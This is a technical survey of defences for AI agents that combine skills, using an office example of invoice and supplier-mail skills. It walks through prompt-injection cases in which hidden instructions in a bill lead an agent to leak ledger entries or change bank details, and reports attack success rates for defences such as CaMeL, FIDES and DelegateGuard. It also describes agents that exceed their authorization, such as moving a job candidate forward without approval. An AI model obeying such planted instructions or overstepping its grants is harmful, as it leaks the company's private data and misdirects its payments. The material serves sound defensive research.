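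Miller and colleagues draw two lessons from the case. First, a program must be able to select which of its permissions it is using, or it can't reserve each one for its proper purpose. Second, a name should never be separated from the permission to use the thing it names, or a name supplied by one person can be combined with another person's permission. A system that follows the second lesson also follows the first, because including a reference in a request selects the permission.

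### Wrappers that narrow and revoke

A plain reference gives full and permanent access. To give less, its holder can create a wrapper, a new object that keeps the original reference and forwards only some messages, and share a reference to the wrapper instead. Limiting access this way is called attenuation. For example, the host could wrap the mail service in an object that accepts any text but always sends it to the same supplier.

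Revocation uses a wrapper too, by a method that Redell described in 1974:

1. The host creates a forwarder and a switch that controls it.
2. It gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes the agent's messages to the supplier object.
4. When the job ends, the host turns the switch off, and the forwarder refuses every message.

The agent still has its reference, but the reference no longer does anything. The same goes for any copy the agent gave to a sub-agent.

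A simple forwarder isn't enough if the object behind it hands out other references. An agent with revocable access to a mailbox could get a direct reference to a message and keep using it after its mailbox access is revoked. Miller describes a stronger wrapper, called a membrane, that also wraps every reference passing through it in either direction, so the host can revoke them all together.

Wrappers combine without any central rule. If the company's wrapper limits mail to known suppliers and a skill author's wrapper allows only short messages, an email has to satisfy both. This is the intersection rule, but it applies only to messages that pass through both wrappers, not to the agent's other permissions. In Miller's example, two people each restrict the same channel without knowing about the other's restriction, and both restrictions hold.

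In a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the capability model. That seems unfair for revocation, which needs only ordinary objects and was already 29 years old when the paper appeared.

However, wrappers make permissions harder to audit. An administrator who lists every program with a reference to the mail service will find the wrappers but not the agents that use them. Miller accepts that such a list is useless and says the analysis has to cover how the wrappers behave. That takes much more work than finding which active skill lists send_mail.

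### The two skills with a capability for each call

Suppose the user selects a bill from a supplier called Acme and asks the agent to check it and tell Acme when to expect payment. The host creates three capabilities:

- read this bill
- read Acme's entries in the ledger
- write to the address on file for Acme

Every tool call must present one of these capabilities, and the call that sends mail has no address field. If the bill contains a hidden instruction to send the ledger to a stranger, the agent can neither read the whole ledger nor write to the stranger. At most, it could send Acme the entries for Acme's own payments.

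Common toolkits for building agents let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are ones the agent may use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) documents this in the public code of LangChain (and its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

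The question of whether to combine permissions by union or intersection still applies to capabilities. The skills' needs add up, and the limits on their authors intersect, as before. But the answer matters less, because adding a capability to email one address is far less dangerous than adding send_mail.

The skill's tool list also serves a different purpose under capability security. The skill's author doesn't know about Acme, so the list can only specify the kind of capability the skill needs, such as "mail to a supplier". The user's task determines which supplier.

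### One model holding every capability

Suppose the user asks the agent to handle bills from Acme and a second supplier, Birch, in the same session. The agent can read the ledger entries for both suppliers and send messages to either one. If Acme's bill contains a hidden instruction to send Acme the entries for Birch, the agent has a valid capability both to read Birch's entries and to write to Acme. Of the four ways to pair a supplier's entries with a recipient, two send the entries to the wrong supplier. With 20 suppliers, 380 of the 400 pairings do.

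Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. By that definition, the agent's permissions aren't ambient, since the model selects a capability for every call. But Miller and colleagues also compare capabilities to keys, and warn that a program that tries every key on its ring may become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the program has to remember what each key is for.

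A model can't reliably pick the right capability, because a bill containing hostile instructions can influence its choice. In practice, anyone whose text reaches the model can use any capability it holds, much as they could with ambient authority.

The host can reduce the danger by giving each model fewer capabilities. It could start a separate sub-agent for each supplier, with only that supplier's capabilities, so no model could send one supplier's entries to another. Or it could offer a narrower capability that sends Acme the payment date straight from the ledger, with no text from the model. A hostile bill couldn't add anything to that email, but the agent also couldn't answer an unusual question from Acme.

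Capabilities can also expire sooner. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, which gives a coding agent temporary capabilities for one part of a task. In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file, requests the second when needed, and loses access to the second once the tests pass. Portico then rejected all 10 attempts to reuse expired capabilities, while a version without revocation allowed all 10. Both versions completed the same tasks.

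Portico's protection depends on a written contract for each task, which sets out what the agent may request and when each capability ends. Revoking a capability doesn't remove anything from the model's context, so if the agent had already read Birch's entries, it could still send them to Acme after losing access to the ledger.

### How DelegateGuard checks purpose

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, attach a purpose to each capability and check it in a program outside the model. A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's task into a first grant, and agents can pass on narrower grants to other agents. A grant has seven parts:

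G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is its purpose. L is the set of labels on the data it may move, O the operations it may perform, and S the destinations it may send to. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether anyone has revoked the grant.

When an agent proposes an action, DelegateGuard allows it only if all of these hold:

1. The agent is the grant's holder.
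2. The action's purpose is the grant's purpose or part of it.
3. The operation is in O.
4. Every label on the data is in L.
5. The destination is in S.
6. Neither this grant nor any grant it came from has been revoked.

Suppose an agent is summarizing a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a second agent. The second agent's grant covers only formatting and lets it send output only to the reply to the user. If it follows a hidden instruction in the contract and tries to send the text to an outside web address, the fifth check fails. If the user cancels the task, revoking the first agent's grant also disables the second agent's.

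The purpose check alone adds little protection, since the agent states the purpose of its own action. In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, agents gained nothing by giving misleading purposes, because the checks on data and destinations still applied.

Grouping data and destinations in one grant is more useful. In the office, a single grant covering both suppliers would let the agent send Birch's entries to Acme, because DelegateGuard checks the label and the destination separately. With one grant per supplier, neither grant allows that combination:

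- separate grants: (L₁ × S₁) ∪ (L₂ × S₂)
- one merged grant: (L₁ ∪ L₂) × (S₁ ∪ S₂)

For 20 suppliers, separate grants allow 20 pairings, while a merged grant allows 400. A host that combines skills should therefore keep each grant intact when adding it to the others. The labels also have to be correct, which is difficult once a model has read both suppliers' entries and written its own email.

### What DelegateGuard stopped

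The main tests use five workplace tasks, such as sorting email and reviewing code, with hostile instructions planted in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The researchers first ran 45 attacks through the checker without a model, and it blocked them all. They note that this shows only that the checker follows its own rules, because every attack broke one of those rules.

They then gave the planted instructions to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every one, and its blocking doesn't depend on the model. Both models are far weaker than the best of 2026, so the rates are poor evidence of how often a current agent would follow such instructions.

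In longer runs, Qwen's agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. DelegateGuard failed in all nine attacked code-review runs, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read, and in no others. The agents completed the legitimate task in all 45 runs without an attack.

A further test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's permissions. A separate set of 10 unauthorized actions consisted of five that the agent took after its task had been cancelled and five that sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

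| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, out of 5 | Unauthorized actions allowed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Filter that looks for the secret in outgoing text | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed list of destinations prevented leaks just as well as DelegateGuard did. The evidence for DelegateGuard's extra mechanisms is in the last column, which covers 10 actions the researchers designed to show what a fixed list can't express.

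Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no checker can prevent the remaining leaks if it ignores what a message contains. If the checker allows a harmless comment in a public place, it must also allow a secret there, because the two requests differ only in content. In the office, the same problem arises with email to any supplier. Capabilities can determine which supplier gets an email, but something else has to check what the email contains.

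### Who writes the narrow grants

DelegateGuard enforces whatever grant the adapter produces. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grants for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Some grants that were too narrow, such as those missing the permission to send, blocked every legitimate task. Someone therefore has to get the grants right for every kind of task the agent performs.

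*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses policies written by hand. It issues a signed capability for each tool call. A capability to send money, for example, lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The policy also marks sensitive values, such as the recipient, that must come from the user's request or another trusted source, so an account number that appears only in an email does not qualify.

AgentCap was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with 949 attacked cases. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 45.63% of cases without AgentCap and 5.09% with it. With the newer GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.23% to zero. AgentCap also lowered the task completion rate when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

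These results probably overstate how well handwritten grants work. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a company can't read its employees' future requests. They also haven't tested the defense against attackers who adapt to it. Handwritten rules also contain mistakes. In a customer-service policy, their analysis tool found that the agent could never delete a customer record, because one rule required something another prohibited.

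Having a model write the grants would save that work. Progent, an earlier system, has the model write its own policy for each task. In Suresh and Gao's comparison using GPT-4o, Progent matched AgentCap on blocking attacks, but when there was no attack, its agents completed 68.04% of tasks, against 78.35% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

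Mellafe Zuvic objects on principle to letting a model write permissions, because hostile text that can corrupt a model's tool call can also corrupt the permission the model writes for that call. He would exclude model output from every stage of writing the policy, even before the agent runs.

*ToolFence* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using a second model as a judge. When the agent needs a capability it lacks, the judge receives the user's request and the kind of capability needed, but not the values in the call, so a stranger's address doesn't reach the judge that way. The hostile text can still influence which capability the agent requests, and one wrong approval authorizes a whole class of later calls.

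The office could use a fixed template to create capabilities, so that neither a person nor the model has to write the grants for each task. When the user selects Acme's bill, that choice identifies the supplier, and the address comes from the company's own records. The template can then create the three capabilities without asking the user anything more.

This works less well when the request is vague. If the user says "deal with this week's bills" without naming a supplier, and the model chooses one from the inbox, a hostile email can influence the choice. The host could instead create one set of capabilities for each supplier with a payment due in the ledger. A bill from a new supplier would then have to wait until someone at the company added that supplier to the records.

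## Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Most agents have a list of tools rather than a separate capability for each supplier, and the host checks each call against that list. In the office example, the ledger leaks through three calls, to read_mail, read_ledger and send_mail, and there is a good reason to allow each one.

A host that checks only whether each tool is allowed permits every sequence of calls to the allowed tools. It can't enforce a rule such as "send nothing after opening a stranger's email". Even a rule about order would be too crude, because the agent calls the same three tools in the same order as in the attack when a user asks it to check a bill and tell the supplier when to expect payment. The two runs differ in which ledger entries leave the company, who receives them, and whose text prompted the message.

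### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The last is easy to overlook because an agent can also send data out by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click.

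| Active skills | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | yes | yes | no |
| Supplier-update | yes | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |

The test correctly passes each skill in the office example alone and fails the two together. But the result depends on facts about the data that a tool's name doesn't show. If staff copy text from suppliers' bills into a notes field in the ledger, read_ledger also brings in untrusted content, and the supplier-update skill fails by itself. An agent with only read_mail and send_mail fails too, because an inbox holds private data and anyone can send mail to it.

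Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The invoice skill is AB and the supplier-update skill is BC, so the rule also allows either skill alone, but not both together without supervision.

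The two tests give different results if the invoice skill can also change a supplier's bank details. A malicious bill could then redirect the next payment without any message leaving the company. Only Meta's test covers this case, because C includes changes of state. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison accepted that his test covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition. He soon objected, in the discussion of that piece, that Meta's rule also has a gap, because A and C can do harm without B. An agent that reads strangers' email and can order goods could waste the company's money without seeing anything private.

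Both tests assume that a host can't reliably filter out hostile text. Willison describes good evidence for this from 2025, a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, adjusting their attacks until they worked. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the defenses' developers had mostly reported near-zero attack success rates.

Meta suggests letting an email agent read only messages from trusted senders, or letting it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Either change would stop the stranger in the office example. A dishonest supplier could still succeed if the company treated its suppliers as trusted.

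### Conflicts between honest skills

Skills can also break a company's policy together when nobody has hidden any instructions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, call this a Conflict of Skills. To find such conflicts, they sort the operations in each skill by what they can do:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Read | Gets information from outside the inputs it was given |
| Transform | Reformats, filters or combines information |
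| Assess | Produces a score, recommendation or judgment |
| Externalize | Sends information to another person or system |
| Mutate | Changes a lasting record |
| Execute | Runs code or a command |

Skills conflict when one skill's output reaches another without the restrictions that should come with it. In one recruiting case, one skill assessed a candidate, a second recommended a final interview, and a third could update the hiring records. The agent treated the recommendation as approval and moved the candidate to the next stage without authorization. In another case, an internal report that mentioned a pay exception went to an outside partner. The Rule of Two would permit both if the company trusted its own records, because the agents would have had only B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally).

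The researchers first tested 60 requests that named the skills to use. All the skills were publicly available and had passed a security scan. The agent violated policy on 41 requests when it had all the named skills, and on five when it had only one. It completed 55 tasks in each condition. The researchers picked combinations they expected to conflict, so the results show that conflicts exist but not how common they are. Limiting the agent to one skill may also have removed the operation that would have done the harm.

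In the main test, the agents chose skills for themselves. Zheng and colleagues gave five models, each in three agent programs, 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business. Each field had 49 to 73 published skills, and the researchers added two or three of their own without changing the agents' permissions. They designed the new skills to interact badly with the existing ones, though the new skills passed the same scan. They then counted data leaks, unauthorized changes and unauthorized code execution.

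Adding the researchers' skills raised the share of runs with a violation from 35.0% to 58.5%, with 4,320 runs in each condition. The most robust model, GPT-5.6, violated policy in about a third of its runs after the additions. The larger number of skills doesn't seem to be the cause. In one of the agent programs, adding the same number of randomly chosen skills lowered the rate from 31.9% to 26.4%, though the researchers drew only one random set. A scanner that looks for risks across skills gave the same number of severe warnings before and after the researchers added their own skills.

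The starting rate is perhaps more worrying, since agents broke policy in over a third of runs before anyone had tampered with the skills. A language model judged the violations, and each task ran once per condition, so some of the differences are noise. Between the two conditions, 1,162 runs went from compliant to violating and 150 went from violating to compliant.

### Forbidding combinations

Organizations have long kept certain jobs apart, so that the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. Static separation of duty forbids giving one person both roles. Dynamic separation of duty lets a person have both but not activate them in the same session. In the ANSI standard for role-based access control, a dynamic rule consists of a set of roles R and a number n, which is at least two. Every session s must satisfy:

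|active(s) ∩ R| < n

For the office, R would contain the two skills and n would be 2, so the host would refuse to activate the second skill. The Rule of Two has the same form with n = 3, but it counts properties of the agent instead of roles. That makes it easier to maintain, because the company could mark each tool once with the properties it gives the agent. With 20 skills, someone would otherwise have to review 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

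Dynamic separation can work better for agents than for people. A person who closes one session and opens another remembers what they read in the first, but an agent that starts with an empty context doesn't, provided the sessions share no memory or files. Within a session, a skill should count as active even after its permissions lapse, because its text can still influence the agent.

In Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), the files a user chooses to read determine which others they can read later. The policy was designed for financial consultants, who may advise competing companies. It groups files by company, and companies into conflict classes such as banks or oil companies. A consultant can start with any company. After reading one bank's files, they can't read another bank's, but they can still read an oil company's. This resembles history-based access control,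 except that permissions depend on the data someone has read instead of the code that has run.

Brewer and Nash also restrict where a consultant can write. Otherwise, a consultant could copy one bank's secrets into an oil company's file, where a colleague who advises a rival bank could read them. A consultant may therefore write to a company's file only if they can't read any other company's information, except information disguised so that nobody can identify the company.

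A host could apply the same idea to the Rule of Two. Let H be the properties the session has already used and prop(t) those that tool t would bring. The host allows t only if:

|H ∪ prop(t)| ≤ 2

To keep the example simple, suppose read_mail brings only A, read_ledger only B and send_mail only C:

| What the agent has done so far | Tool the host removes |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or used only one of the tools | none |
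| Opened a bill and read the ledger | send_mail |
| Read the ledger and emailed a supplier | read_mail |
| Opened a bill and emailed a supplier | read_ledger |

The user can start either job without choosing a role, and the stranger can't get the ledger. But the agent can't check a bill and then email the supplier about it in the same session. And if the model carelessly opens an email it didn't need and then reads the ledger, the user has to start again before the model can send anything.

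### Switching roles and isolating skills

Instead of blocking the second role, a host can make it replace the first. For example, when a user or program assumes a role in AWS, AWS issues temporary credentials with that role's permissions and doesn't add the caller's own. The effective permissions are then P(r) for the current role r, not a union.

If the office agent switches between an invoice role and a supplier-update role, it never has all three tools at once, but the ledger can still leak:

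1. In the invoice role, the agent opens the hostile bill.
2. The host switches it to the supplier-update role. The agent loses read_mail, but the text of the bill stays in its context.
3. The agent follows the bill's instructions, reads the ledger and emails it to the outsider.

Every call is within the permissions of the role active at the time. In the reverse order, the switch does protect the ledger, because the agent has lost send_mail before it opens any bill. In a similar example from Meta, an agent first uses the internet, then loses outward communication before it gets access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that could return to its first role would get send_mail back with the hostile text still in its context.

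For two-way switching, the host must give each role a fresh context, which is what Meta means by a new session. It must also keep the old credentials away from the agent. Assuming an AWS role doesn't cancel the caller's original credentials, so a program with both sets can use either.

IBM's watsonx Orchestrate isolates skills from one another, but tools attached to the agent itself can undo that isolation. If a developer attached send_mail to the agent, the invoice skill alone would have everything the attack needs.

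Isolated skills also have to exchange results to finish a joint task, and a summary of a bill could repeat the bill's hostile instructions to the next agent.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets the host combine skills by tracking where each piece of data came from. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two properties to track, integrity (how far the data can be trusted) and confidentiality (how sensitive it is). A host can express confidentiality as a list of people who may read the data.

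Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining labels. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For sources x and y:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The host then checks two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it comes from a context with no untrusted data. The second allows a message to go only to people who may read everything it draws on. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a message through if it satisfies either policy, so a user's own request can release data to people who couldn't otherwise read it, but a stranger's email can't.

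In the office, suppose Acme may read its own bills and ledger entries, and likewise Birch. The agent has read a bill in each case below, so its context is untrusted and the list of readers decides:

| What the agent has read | Who may read the result | Recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's bill and Acme's ledger entries | company, Acme | Acme | allow |
| A stranger's bill and the whole ledger | company | stranger | block |
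| Bills and ledger entries for Acme and Birch | company | Acme | block |

A list of tools can't distinguish the first case from the second. In the third, the labels stop the agent from sending Birch's entries to Acme. Capabilities couldn't prevent that when one model held all of them. But the labels also stop the agent from sending Acme a harmless note about Acme's own payment. The host has to assume that the model used every text in its context, so after a few emails, an agent may be unable to write to anyone outside the company.

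### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a Python program that carries out the request.
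2. CaMeL runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. CaMeL records which data each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy.

The program might open Acme's bill, use the quarantined model to extract the invoice number, look up the payment date, and email the date to Acme's address on file. A malicious bill can supply a false invoice number, but it can't add a step to the program that sends another email. If the program took the recipient's address from the bill, the final check could still block the email.

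Planning first doesn't work well when the task is in the data, as in "do what this email asks". In one test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the planning model handled a request to follow a file's instructions by writing a branch for each available tool. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose which branch ran.

Garby and colleagues also found that when a secret decides whether the program changes a value, CaMeL marks the value as secret only if the change takes place. If the program skips the change, the value still counts as public, even though someone who sees it can work out the secret. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies have no natural way to cover a whole run. For example, a company couldn't easily require the agent to eventually reply to every supplier whose bill it has checked.

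### How FIDES decides what to read

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time and lets the model choose when to look at untrusted data:

1. Every tool result arrives with labels for integrity and confidentiality.
2. If a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
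3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The extract goes into a new variable with its own label.
4. The model can also open the variable. FIDES then adds the data's label to the context, which may rule out later actions.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the context and the inputs against the policy.

A company can also limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. It might then let the agent act on that answer even when it is based on a stranger's email, because one bit can't carry an instruction. The answer can still be wrong. For example, a hostile bill might trick the quarantined model into answering that an unpaid invoice is due today.

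Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Suresh and Gao later used for AgentCap. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent. Costa and colleagues had labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. A company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

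The checks also stopped legitimate work, though usually less of it with FIDES. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A stronger model used the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

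### Results on newer models

In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks reduced the share of tasks it completed from 66.7% with one model and 70.8% with the other to 37.5% with both. The checks added little security in this test. With MiMo-v2.5, one of the two models, attackers succeeded in four of 382 completed runs without the checks and in none of 357 with them. CaMeL already stopped most attacks by writing its program before reading untrusted data, since two-thirds of the attacks needed steps that the program would never include.

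*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of the original AgentDojo attack cases it selected worked on a recent model, even without a defense. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's advantage over the filter may be only two attacks. Filters tend to do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

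Letting someone approve exceptions can recover much of the lost work. *Flowsh* (2026), which extends flow labels to an agent's shell, warns that blocking without an approval process can stop harmless tasks. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Their agent, Prudentia, completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any human approval. Endorsement is risky because the user may overlook a hostile instruction in a long email and authorize everything that follows from it.

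Garby and colleagues put endorsements into the program that the planning model writes before it sees untrusted data. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its own checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine payment request from a false one in the same file.

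Zheng and colleagues tested similar checks on conflicting skills. Before an agent sends data, changes a record or runs code, their guard checks where the information came from and whether anyone has authorized that action. On recruiting tasks, violations fell from 235 to 24 of 360 runs (65.3% to 6.7%), while the completion of legitimate tasks barely changed. But the guard blocked violations in only 115 runs, too few to explain the whole drop. In another 221 runs, the agents took no effective risky action. The guard also relies on GPT-5 to interpret ambiguous evidence, so it is less certain than a fixed label check.

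Flow labels have begun to appear in products. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. GitHub's MCP server labels text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as private. An agent that has read both kinds of text can't post publicly without a person's review. The host enforces this rule, which applies Willison's test.

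FIDES became an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public unless the developer has labeled it. If the office's developer forgot to label read_mail and read_ledger, the agent could open the stranger's bill and send out the ledger without failing any checks.

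## Passing permissions down a chain of agents

Several of the defenses described so far divide a job among agents, so that the agent that reads a stranger's bill can't send mail. This creates a delegation chain, which runs from the user through one or more agents to the tool that acts. Someone has to decide how much of the user's permission to pass on at each step.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on this problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They describe five layers of principals: the user, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. In a well-formed system, permission narrows as it passes down these layers. They found few documented systems that reliably let people trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

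### The narrowing rule

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the rule as a formula. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may perform, the classes of data D it may touch, and a list X of pairs of actions that it may not combine in one session. Two scopes combine like this:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ⊓ stands for the meet, a term from the mathematics of ordered sets. The meet of two scopes is the most permissive scope that goes beyond neither of them. The prohibited pairs form a union because a longer list of prohibitions allows less. For agent pᵢ, which receives its task from pᵢ₋₁, the rule is:

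S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

An agent gets only the permissions that its delegator has and its own role allows. The host computes these permissions, so the agent cannot influence the result.

Suppose a clerk asks the office agent to deal with a bill from the supplier Acme. The office agent starts a bill checker, which starts a helper to look up payments:

| Hop | Principal | What its own role allows | What it receives |
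|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clerk | read_mail, read_ledger, send_mail, change_bank_details; supplier payments | the same |
| 1 | Office agent | read_mail, read_ledger, send_mail; payments and salaries | read_mail, read_ledger, send_mail; payments |
| 2 | Bill checker | read_mail, read_ledger, change_bank_details; payments | read_mail, read_ledger; payments |
| 3 | Payment lookup | read_ledger, send_mail; Acme's payments | read_ledger; Acme's payments |

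Access to salaries is lost at the first hop because the clerk isn't allowed to see them. The clerk and the bill checker both have permission to change bank details, but the office agent between them doesn't, so the bill checker can't change them in this chain. The lookup helper can't send mail because the bill checker's role doesn't include send_mail, even though the lookup helper's and office agent's roles do.

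Suppose the office agent's role also forbids combining read_mail with send_mail. Both sub-agents inherit that prohibition and can't remove it. The host keeps one history for the whole session, so the agents can't get around the ban by dividing the two actions between them. Once the bill checker has opened an email, the office agent can't send one.

It also stops the agents from checking a bill and then writing to the supplier. To allow this, Muruaga's design lets whoever starts the session declare a task that lifts the restriction on particular pairs. The declaration must be made before the session begins, so that no model can influence it. But lifting the restriction on this pair for a legitimate job also lifts it for any instructions hidden in the bill.

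The formula assumes that each agent has one delegator. As Surapani and colleagues point out, chains can also branch and merge, such as when a clerk's agent and the finance director's agent both use the same lookup helper. Combining the two callers' scopes would let the clerk benefit from the director's permissions. Using a separate copy of the helper for each caller avoids this. Felt and colleagues used the same approach in their defense for Android apps.

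### Limits on depth, effect and cost

An agent with narrow permissions can still do a lot of damage if it uses them often enough. Muruaga therefore sets six ceilings for each session, on the number of delegation steps, the cumulative "blast radius" (how much damage the agents could do), irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of work across different domains, and computing cost. Agents can't negotiate these ceilings, which can only stay the same or fall along the chain.

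For the blast radius, the company gives each resource r a score from 0 to 1. If βᵢ is the ceiling for agent pᵢ and uᵢ is the amount already used, the agent can reach:

{r in R(S(pᵢ)) : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ}

Suppose the ceiling is 0.6 and the office agent uses 0.2 before it delegates. The bill checker inherits that 0.2 as its starting total, so it can reach only resources that score 0.4 or less. If each sub-agent started from zero, an agent could get the full 0.6 again by delegating. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent, but the proof depends on this inherited total.

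The proof covers a single chain of agents. If the office agent starts three sub-agents at once, they need to share one running total, because otherwise each could use the full remaining 0.4.

A depth limit alone doesn't keep the number of agents small either. If agents each start five sub-agents until they reach a limit of three layers, there would be 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. The cost ceiling stops a chain like that.

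Muruaga tested the rules on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The program correctly allowed 23 actions and blocked the other 76. Since the same person wrote the rules, the program and the scenarios, this mostly shows that the program follows its rules. Narrowing a scope took a median of 0.015 milliseconds, which is too short a delay to justify skipping it.

The larger tests used standard benchmarks for single agents, so they are better evidence about the prohibited pairs and the declared task than about delegation. In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already complied. The success rate of data theft and other exfiltration fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In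 separate runs, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to perform. Removing a single pair from the prohibited list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

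### Acting for someone else

The narrowing rule determines how much an agent may do, but a service such as the ledger also needs to know on whose behalf the agent is asking. In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, worked out a notation for this. It builds compound principals from simple ones:

| Principal | Meaning | Office example |
|---|---|---|
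| A as R | A acting in role R, with reduced powers | The clerk, using only the bill-checking role |
| B quoting A | B says that A made a request, without proof that A delegated to B | An agent says the clerk wants a payment made |
| B for A | B makes a request for A, with proof of the delegation | An agent presents the clerk's signed delegation |
| A ∧ B | A and B both make the request | The clerk and a manager both sign a payment |

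A principal that adopts a role can't regain its full powers from within that role, so roles are useful for running untrusted software, which stays limited however it behaves. The user can still regain full powers through another process that kept the original credentials.

Each resource has a list of the principals whose requests it accepts, and "B for A" can have its own entry. The ledger could accept requests that the office agent makes on the clerk's behalf but refuse those the agent makes on its own behalf. A longer chain is written "C for (B for A)", so the ledger could also treat the lookup helper differently from the agent that started it.

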